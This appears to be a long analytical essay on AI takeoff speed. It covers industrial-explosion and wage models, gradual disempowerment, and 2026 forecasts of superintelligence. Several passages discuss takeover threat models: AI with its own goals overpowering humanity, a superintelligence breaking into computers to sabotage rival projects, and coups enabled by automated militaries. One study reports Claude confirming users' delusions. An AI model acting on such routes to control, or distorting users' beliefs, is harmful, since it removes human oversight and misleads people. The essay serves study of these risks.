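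Another reason chips are the most worrying bottleneck is that the government tables group many products together, which can hide one that is unusually hard to make. A reader suggested that factories might not be able to double their output of the most advanced chips every year, however much money they spent. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, but he conceded that he hadn't studied the problem in detail. His reply leaves the question open, because a shortage of even a small part can halt production if nothing else can replace it.

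### Starting from today's economy

These doubling times describe an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Today's rich economies produce mainly services and consumer goods, and have few of the machines that make other machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift from today's economy to one dominated by heavy industry, while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level.

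Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment. If half of all output goes into investment and new equipment takes an average of six months to start operating, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. By Christiano's test, this would probably count as a slow takeoff, because energy output would double over a four-year period before it doubled within a single year.

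The estimate starts on the day machines can do all the work, so it leaves out however long that takes to arrive. It also assumes that investors start moving money at once. On the other hand, it holds technology fixed for a decade in which AI would presumably be inventing things. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, who do allow for new technology, discuss a case for the physical economy eventually doubling every week in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

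### The odds of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output in a year is at least 30% higher than in any earlier year. This definition excludes rapid growth that is only a recovery from a disaster. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. The slowest of Binder's estimates in the table above, a doubling every three years, would fall just short, though he measures physical production rather than its monetary value.

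They give three arguments for expecting explosive growth. The broadest is Davidson's, that AI could restore the old loop between output and ideas. Using estimates of how much harder ideas are becoming to find, they calculate that growth would accelerate if a 10% increase in machines and AI workers raised output by more than about 6.8%, before counting any new technology. Economists usually expect such an increase to raise output by close to 10%.

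Another argument is that cheap AI workers could speed up growth even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware equal to a human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, output would grow by more than 30% a year if people saved a fifth of their income, as they do in many countries. But if the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, the argument would require people to save everything they earned. Falling hardware prices would reduce the required saving over time.

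Their last argument is that the one-off jump in output described earlier could be large enough to count as explosive growth if it happened within a decade or two.

Against these, they weigh nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | A main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | Most countries would have to hold firm for decades |
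| Shortages of land, energy or equipment | Unlikely | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | Growth would still surge as the last tasks went |
| AI too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | Unlikely | Humans would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Growth that official statistics miss | Unlikely | Past errors have been small |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | More AI workers would raise output anyway |
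| A preference for human-made goods | Very unlikely | It probably covers only 5–10% of tasks |
| No such effect from earlier technologies | Very unlikely | None of them could replace workers in general |
| Limits set by physics | Very unlikely | The economy is still far below them |

They think explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all human work, and they call any probability below 20% unreasonably low. They say Davidson's 2021 study gave a probability of about 30% under a similar condition.

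An even chance is compatible with each objection being unlikely to succeed, because only one has to. Suppose, for illustration, that the objections were independent, and that each "unlikely" one had a 15% chance of succeeding and each "very unlikely" one a 5% chance. The chance that at least one succeeded would then be 64%. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the objections aren't independent. For example, if AI is very good at solving problems, it will probably find ways around several bottlenecks at once, so the chance that at least one of them holds is lower than this calculation suggests.

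Regulation seems the hardest to judge. Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI to the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. Britain banned the export of key machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out from the 1780s until Parliament gave up in the 1840s. Binder similarly expects a ban in one country to send factories to another. But Britain was trying to keep a technology to itself, while governments that feared AI would be trying to prevent its use, including at home. The ban's failure is therefore good evidence that valuable technology spreads, but weaker evidence about whether frightened governments could agree to go slowly.

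### Evidence from 2026

By 2026 AI had spread widely but not deeply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of their business, based on a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026. These firms were often large, so they employed 32% of workers. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer areas.

Firms expected the share using AI to rise from 18% to 22% within six months. If the ratio of users to non-users kept rising at that rate, 90% of firms would be using AI after about seven more years. This would be much faster than electrification, but the survey counts a firm as a user even if it uses AI very little. Similarly, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of people surveyed used generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter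 of those users used it every day.

The effect on output is harder to see. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives, who reported productivity gains and expected AI to cause small overall job losses in the near term. The same researchers note in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable gains in narrow tasks but calls the evidence for whole economies early and mixed. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Imas at first saw no effect in national statistics, but he changed his assessment in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the US figures.

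Robots are further behind. Binder says the best systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Capable humanoids still cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500 and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Epoch AI estimated that factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. Binder's model has about 20 million robots in total four years after full automation, so its early pace doesn't look impossible.

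Data centres have plenty of funding, but companies are building them faster than suppliers can provide new nuclear plants and power lines. The National Center for Energy Analytics thinks the United States has the technical capacity to supply enough gas and gas-fired power for the next few years, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. If so, law is already slowing construction.

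All this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how AI has spread so far. Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks roughly doubled in speed, but most American firms still didn't use AI. This is much weaker evidence about Binder's estimate, which covers only the period after machines can do all the work. Binder also notes that some economists' forecasts are low because they assume less capable AI. One widely cited estimate, that AI would add about 1% to US output over a decade, effectively assumes that AI stays as capable as it was in 2023.

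Slow adoption may also matter less once AI can do a whole job. Binder expects firms to adopt such systems much as they hire skilled workers, without redesigning everything first. And an industrial explosion wouldn't require most firms to adopt AI. In a simplified version of his model, investors put 0.1% of national output each year into a separate, fully automated industry that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles after about 12 years even if the rest of the economy never changes. The new industry could more easily avoid the habits of existing firms, but it would still need land and power and face legal limits such as permits.

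### Do decisions have to wait for factories?

Machines could gain more influence than humans over decisions either before or after they transform the physical economy. More's argument suggests that physical change has to come first, because a superintelligence that depends on people to build its hardware, fund its projects and carry out its plans has to bargain with them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people use it, not when they develop it. If so, people and institutions would have many chances to limit AI's power, even if it learned to improve itself.

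Military power is another reason to think that factories matter because, as Binder points out, it still depends on industrial capacity. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead can make four times as many weapons as its rival, with few workers. On this view, whoever controls the machines that make other machines eventually gains control over important decisions.

But taking over decisions requires much less equipment than taking over production, because a company can start following an AI's advice without building anything. A forum post, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, describes an interview in which Narayanan himself foresees chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. His theory of slow adoption might still apply, because boards, courts and customers would have to accept the arrangement.

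Davidson and MacAskill expect an industrial explosion to begin with AI directing human labour, and machines to reproduce without human help only later. People would do the lifting and assembling for years after AI had started to plan the work. Most people expected automation to happen in the reverse order. This sequence would let AI influence physical production before robots were cheap or skilful.

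Financial markets had a small version of this in the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes and automated trading probably played a part. Programs were trading faster than any person could follow, though nobody had rebuilt the physical economy for them. Machines made most of the rapid decisions, but people could still stop the market and change its rules. Regulators later introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

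Whether AI needs factories depends on whether people keep cooperating with it. AI can advise on most large decisions with only data centres and willing customers. To keep making decisions after those customers stopped cooperating, it would need other willing people, or machines that could run its power stations and replace its chips.

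## Would humans who are outpaced also be marginalised?

If machine thinking keeps multiplying while human thinking stays constant, the human share of all thinking falls towards zero, but the human shares of production and decisions don't have to fall with it.

In a 1998 reply to Vinge, the physicist Michael Nielsen assumed that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves within a few decades. But he thought it highly questionable that the result would be a "Dominant AI", which seizes control of every area where humans care about being dominant. Very intelligent beings may not want to run other people's lives, or be able to, and Nielsen pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for president. Under his alternative, "Limited AI", the machines fill a niche that humans have never seriously occupied. Humans and bacteria can similarly both be called the dominant species on Earth.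 People might even use such machines, as they use the mould that produces penicillin.

Companies build AI largely to do work that people already do, and its data centres need land and electricity that people also want, so AI is less likely to occupy a separate niche than machines that nobody had designed for human purposes. Nielsen is still right that greater intelligence doesn't produce control by itself. There has to be some route from one to the other, such as markets no longer paying people enough for their work, institutions no longer needing them, or someone taking control by force.

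Anders Sandberg, who also replied to Vinge in 1998, asked when a technology would give its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. He thought that for this to happen, no other technology could be capable of stopping it, even by simple means such as hiding or infiltration. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a competing technology, able to detect attempts to do so, and willing to use the technology despite the risk of irrational counterattacks by desperate groups. Nuclear weapons didn't meet these conditions because the United States couldn't control their development worldwide. Sandberg thought superintelligence was unlikely to meet them either, since there would be competing groups and early prototypes.

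He gave two further reasons for doubting that a small group would leave everyone else behind. The group would lack specialists in many of the fields it needed, and it would gain by trading with less advanced groups. AI that can do any specialist's job weakens the first reason. The second is stronger, but it is less reassuring for people than it seems.

### Why trade doesn't protect wages

Sandberg's point about trade rests on a principle economists call comparative advantage. Suppose a robot can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The robot is better at both jobs, but it gives up five reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. If the person sells each meal for three reports, an hour of cooking earns six reports, while an hour of writing produces only one. The robot's owner also gains, by getting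 each meal for three reports instead of five.

Both sides gain from this trade, but the person may not earn enough to live on, because the buyer can always rent another robot. The person takes an hour to cook two meals, and a robot could do it in six minutes. If robots rent for $300 an hour, nobody will pay the person more than $30 an hour. If the rent falls to $30, the most the person can earn is $3 an hour. If robot rents halved every two years, as computer prices long did, that tenfold fall would take less than seven years.

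On $3 an hour, the person can still buy as many reports and meals as before, because those now cost a tenth as much too. But robots can't make everything cheaper. A room that still costs $20 a night takes nearly seven hours' work to pay for, up from 40 minutes at the old wage. How well people could live on their wages would therefore depend on the price of land, energy and anything else that stayed scarce.

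### What economic models predict

Hanson worked out what this would mean for a whole economy. He announced the first version of his model in September 1998, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The fuller account in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* starts from the equation

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*α* × *K*^*β* × *M*^*γ*

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. The exponents determine how much each input matters. Labour includes human workers and any machines intelligent enough to replace them.

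While machine workers cost too much to be worth building, wages rise in step with output per person. Cheaper computers help workers, as carriages once made horses more useful. Once machine workers pay for themselves, investors keep building them until human labour is worth no more than the machine labour that could replace it. People are then in the position of horses after cars arrived, and their wages fall as fast as computer prices.

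With exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for capital and 0.02 for computers, Hanson found that annual growth would jump from 4.3% to 45%, while wages halved every two years. After ten years at those rates, output would be about 90 times as large and wages 1/32 of their original level. Human wages would fall from 25% of output to about 0.01%.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model work as a collection of tasks, with machines taking over the simplest ones first. Automation raises wages at first because it makes the economy more productive. But if machines become able to do more tasks than the existing stock of machines can cover, people have to do some of those tasks too, and they earn only what a machine would.

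In their example, the economy starts with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. If that ratio stayed the same, workers would lose their scarcity value when machines could do about 82% of tasks (4.6 divided by 5.6), well before full automation. Their figures imply that wages start at about 1.4 units of output and are 0.5 after the collapse, nearly two-thirds lower. The table shows their four scenarios.

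| Scenario | Time until machines can do everything | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | 5 years | Collapse after about three years |
| A burst of automation, then slow progress | Never | Collapse early, then start to recover around year nine |

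Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about the level of wages but agrees about their share of income. He separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Energy, food and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. As computing power grows, machines take on all the bottleneck work. People can't keep some of it for themselves, because the amount they do would stay fixed while the machines' output grew, and this would soon limit growth in the rest of the economy.

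A worker's wage then settles at no more than the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Output keeps growing with computing power, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo notes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

Restrepo still finds that total wages are at least as high as before AGI. A group of workers could always cut itself off from AI and produce what it used to, so in a competitive market workers must earn at least that much. He accepts that the argument fails if the group also needs land or other scarce resources, because it would have to outbid the AI economy for them. His pre-AGI baseline is an economy with no computing power at all, so it doesn't follow that wages will stay above today's.

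The models disagree about how far wages fall mainly because they make different assumptions about what else is scarce. Restrepo's model has only two inputs, computing power and human skill, so nothing else can run short. In Hanson's, doubling every input raises output by only about 71%, so each extra machine adds less than the last. In Korinek and Suh's, workers start out with machinery that its owners can later use without them. Real workers need land, energy and equipment, so a fall in wages seems more likely than Restrepo's main result suggests. But Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise again after a collapse if AI speeds up research. If machines can do everything, it is much safer to predict that labour's share of income would shrink than to predict what would happen to wages.

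Humans could be marginalised even without a fast takeoff. By Restrepo's figures, all the world's computers together perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18, so the combined brainpower of 8.3 billion people is still far greater. If AI could do all work as efficiently as the brain, and computing power grew by a steady factor of 2.5 a year, labour's share of income would fall below 1% within about 17 to 22 years.

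Speed matters more if there are always some tasks left for people. In that case, Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep rising under gradual automation, because investment keeps up with it. A sudden burst of automation can depress wages for years, even though people never run out of work.

### Living on capital, or on work that people want from people

People who owned the machines could become richer even as wages fell. In Hanson's example, a wage of $50,000 would fall to about $1,600 after ten years. But an investment income of $5,000 a year would grow to about $450,000 over the same period if the person kept the same share of the world's capital. *What the Future Holds*, which reports a conversation with Hanson, reaches the same conclusion for humanity as a whole. Machines would vastly outnumber people and earn only enough to keep running, while people lived well above that level.

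The average doesn't show the large difference between those who own capital and those who don't. Even owners would have to reinvest quickly to keep their share. If total capital grew at 45% a year and one family's grew at only 35%, its share would fall by nearly two-thirds in ten years. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. Either policy could prevent poverty, but people would then rely on governments to keep paying them and to enforce their property rights.

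Wages would also hold up better if people wanted some services only from other people. Hanson tried a version of his model in which human-only jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, a fifth of labour's original 0.25. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise along with output. If human labour's share of output dropped from 25% to 5% overnight, wages would fall to about a fifth of their old level, but would recover within six years at that growth rate.

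This effect is surprisingly large for such a small part of the economy, and it depends on people continuing to insist that humans do this work. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They suggest the preference might weaken if AI judges were demonstrably fairer, because it would be hard to justify leaving verdicts to people who made more mistakes, or if people eventually couldn't tell a robot priest from a human one.

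Governments could reserve more jobs for humans by law. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start holding automation back in year 14, and wages would keep rising instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost everything it could have produced. It could accept that loss if its rivals also held automation back, but otherwise they would soon be far richer and better armed.

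### When institutions no longer need people

Governments and companies serve people partly because people can vote, strike and shop elsewhere. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these institutions also can't work without people, and that this less visible reason may matter more. Workers have received about 60% of US output for over a century. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. States' need for taxpayers, officials and soldiers has encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights.

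Companies and governments could stop depending on people through many separate decisions to use AI. A company might replace its managers with AI because its competitors have done so, and a government might automate its army because a rival has. This could happen without anyone planning a takeover, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Once a state gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies, it has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. If machines also do the policing, there may be no human officers who could refuse an order to break up a protest.

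Kulveit and colleagues expect attempts to fix one part of the problem to make another part worse. For example, a state could prevent poverty by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then rely for money on a state that no longer depends on them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but have little influence on what happens. The researchers compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than before but are marginal within modern states. In the absolute kind, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in what looks like a wealthy economy.

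The best real comparison is with "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI use, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and describes most of their citizens as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where most citizens live comfortably but have little say in how the king governs. Moravec's comfortable retirement, which he modelled on the Gulf states, could therefore leave people equally powerless. Norway is more encouraging because it was a democracy long before it found oil and remains one, although it also still depends on its people's work. Its history supports the paper's advice to pass such taxes early, while governments still need their citizens.

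Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual disempowerment scenarios leave out too much of how societies behave, because they include only feedback that makes matters worse. In practice, people notice what is happening to them, disagree about what it means and organise against it. Serious conflict might even begin before advanced AI arrives, just because people expect it to.

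Jedlička is probably right that the decline wouldn't be smooth. But people need leverage to resist. A strike, for example, works because the employer needs the strikers. People would have the most leverage early on, when the loss of influence was hardest to see. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a fast takeoff, and a slow one would give people more time to act while institutions still needed them.

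Votes and legal rights protect people better than wages do, because they don't depend on being useful. Pensioners do little paid work in most rich countries, yet governments are often afraid to cut their pensions. That protection works as long as officials count the votes honestly and courts and police enforce the result. Today, the people who do those jobs can refuse to take part in a fraud. If machines did them, votes would protect people only to the extent that people controlled the machines.

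### Advisers and figureheads

People could also keep every important post and still lose influence over decisions. *ESP*, a blog post from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology and other new technologies, predicted that machines would take over from the bottom up, replacing bank tellers first and bank presidents last. There would probably always be human figureheads, many convinced they were really in charge. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still pass laws but ask AI which ones to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

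People can follow advice without becoming figureheads, just as patients follow their doctors' advice without losing control of their lives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes dependence from disempowerment, defining people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A president who always follows an AI's advice has delegated power if they could dismiss the AI and govern competently without it, but has much less choice if they could no longer govern without it.

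Humans who are outpaced can become marginalised without anyone's goals changing. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who relies on an AI adviser. As the reliance deepens, the person can achieve less and less by ignoring the advice. Suppose a company would make $100 million a year without the adviser and makes $150 million with it. It lets its own planners go, and ten years later it could make only $60 million without the adviser. Dismissing the adviser would have cost $50 million a year at the start but would now cost $90 million, so the company will tolerate much worse advice before doing so.

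The best measurements so far concern individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They counted people as disempowered if they came to hold false beliefs, made value judgements that weren't really their own, or acted against their values. Losing a skill didn't count by itself, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to go where they want.

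Claude models classified the conversations. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. They found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

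These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to tell the chatbot. The classifications are also fairly rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels.

Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, it became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. If those ratings reflect what people want, companies that train AI on them could make the problem worse without meaning to.

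This is useful evidence that some people hand over personal decisions and like doing so, but much weaker evidence about institutions, because someone who lets Claude write their love letters hasn't lost any influence over the government. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between the two, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone. If AI had distorted the judgement of the people in those teams, more and more important work would stop reflecting what people value.

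To measure the loss of human influence over institutions, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. Armed forces would need separate measures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority. It also calls for research to define gradual disempowerment clearly, which is necessary for measuring how much has occurred.

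### Taking control by force

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss two kinds of forcible takeover. AI systems with goals of their own might overpower humanity, or a small group of people might use superintelligence to seize power. In the second case, humans would still make the important decisions, but nearly all of humanity would have no part in them.

Sandberg's conditions are a good test of either kind. The United States would probably have had to start another war to keep its nuclear monopoly by force. A superintelligent AI might meet the conditions more easily. If it could break into almost any computer, it could find rival projects and sabotage them without killing anyone, so its owner would not have to be as willing to do harm. But a rival could keep its work off the internet, and a government that felt threatened might attack the data centres.

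A forcible takeover by a single project is therefore the route to marginalisation that depends most on speed. A project a few months ahead would still have strong rivals if AI's abilities doubled every year, but not if they doubled every month. A fast takeoff would also give governments less time to find out what a project could do.

A slow takeoff could still end in a takeover by force. A coup normally needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. If governments replaced them with machines over 30 years, a few people who controlled the software might be able to carry one out. No AI project would need a lead over its rivals, because the state would already have given its weapons to the machines.

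### Obedient AI and enhanced humans

The most direct answer to all these worries is to build AI that reliably does what people want. Such AI would rule out a machine revolt. It would also let people make their own decisions while machines did nearly all the thinking, as Good hoped when he imagined a docile ultraintelligent machine.

Obedient AI would make it easier for people to seize power, because it wouldn't refuse orders as soldiers sometimes do. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore reject the view that everything depends on whether AI shares its makers' goals. Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about institutions, because every AI in an economy could follow its instructions perfectly while competition between the owners produced a result that hardly anyone wanted.

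Widely available obedient AI could also strengthen people's influence. Citizens could ask it to explain a law or check a minister's claims, and groups could use it to reach agreements that are now too complicated to negotiate. This would help most if people could choose between independent systems. If one company or government supplied everyone's AI adviser, it could influence everyone at once.

People could add computing power to their own minds instead of relying on separate machines. Kurzweil expected this, and it would keep some humans involved in fast decisions. But if the brain performs at most 10^18 operations a second, someone who added 10^20 would do only about 1% of their thinking with their brain. Their wishes might still direct the other 99%, but to make sure of that, engineers would have to solve much the same problem as in building a separate AI that does what people want.

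## How soon and how fast do forecasters now expect it, and what does speed change?

People would have a better chance of keeping control of machines if they had decades to prepare. In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, several well-known forecasters concluded that the world may have only a year or two to prepare.

Forecasters' dates are hard to compare because they refer to different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six such events, including the first AI with a given ability, the first effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and a takeover that everyone can see. An AI that did all of a company's research might exist for months before it changed anything in a factory or a hospital.

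### From automated research to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could do all white-collar work. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected the first milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down a great deal. They gave the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

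These forecasts imply a short takeoff. Suppose a forecaster gives the first milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and the second a 50% chance. If the second can't come before the first, then it follows within about a year in five out of six of the futures where the first arrives by that date.

Forecast dates had already been moving closer. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that project member Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

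Their model starts by estimating how much "effective compute", meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, an Automated Coder would need. The original version based this estimate on METR's measurements of task length, but nobody knows how long a task AI must complete before it can replace a whole team of programmers. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to base it on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, because a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If it doubles every six months, engineers who work 3 times as fast with AI now will work 5 times as fast after six months and 9 times as fast after a year.

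In November the group kept the model but discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's findings. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the doubling in speed, which Lifland and colleagues translate into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In the remaining futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2-fold, the median moved later because this ruled out many of the futures with the fastest growth.

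The February date deserves some suspicion. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, so the new result comes from a small and extreme group of simulations. That low probability may mean the model is flawed, in which case those simulations are a poor guide too. Lifland and colleagues looked for a flaw but reached no firm conclusion. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and at the low end of its range the same arithmetic gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.2, which would justify a much smaller change in the forecast.

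Simpler methods give somewhat later dates. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", an AI's skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027. Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, although staff may overestimate this. None of these methods allows for further acceleration as AI takes over more research, so the dates could be too late. But they all depend heavily on a short period at one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

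The group's best-known forecast, the *AI 2027* scenario, describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about 18 months instead of 12. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo's preliminary figure was 75%. Based on METR's findings, AI's contribution to research was then five months ahead of the scenario. AI could be behind the scenario on tests of ability and ahead of it on speeding up research, but only for a short time.

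### What changed Christiano's mind

Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for a slow takeoff, gave three talks in November and an interview to Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if AI developers don't slow down. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that humans would have very little chance of controlling. He thought the risk of an AI takeover within the year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

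In an earlier interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano gave AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. The two forecasts may use different definitions of success, but the change is large under any plausible definition.

His main worry for the near future was AI increasingly automating its own development, which rapidly increases both the amount and the quality of research labour. Mowshowitz presents Christiano's forecast as a prominent reaction to METR's report. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

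That is right about the mechanism, since Christiano always expected AI to speed up AI research. His 2018 claim that weaker systems would come before stronger ones has also held up well so far.

But he also expected the weaker systems to transform the economy first, and he would be wrong about that if superintelligence arrived by late 2027. At 3% annual growth, world output rises by about 13% in four years, far short of the doubling that his test for a slow takeoff requires. Patel asked him why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled in speed. One possible answer is that customers are slower to use better models than the companies' own researchers are.

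Christiano can therefore keep his view that progress is continuous. But he now gives substantial weight to a possibility he had never ruled out, that progress will be so steep that the economy has no time to respond.

### Later dates

Patel said that earlier in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He expects this soon after AI matches the best AI researchers.

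Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and that a sensible plan has to work whether or not it arrives then.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 study of explosive growth and now works at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In a discussion with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10–20% chance that a software explosion, something like ten years of progress in six months, would happen within three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil doubts there is enough evidence that AI could keep improving that much on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of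 real-world data. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Even so, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge, and that either one called for a serious plan. This seems reasonable, because few governments would ignore a 10% chance of such a large change within three years.

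People who expected fast AI progress have recently made more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. But these forecasts covered progress before AI had automated research, and nobody yet has a record of predicting what happens after that.

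In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts how soon superintelligence would follow AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question in 2022, the medians for the same periods were 10% and 60%. The 2022 survey asked about the time after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, a more advanced starting point that should have made the remaining step shorter. Both surveys came before ChatGPT, so they are weaker evidence of what researchers think now.

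| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence | About 1 year, or 18 months at 65% of its pace |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that replaces all human AI researchers | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | Within about a year, if both arrive in 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | One-in-three chance within 1 year |
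| Patel | AI as good as the best AI researchers | AI as good as the best experts in every field | Up to about 3 years |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of about 14 years |
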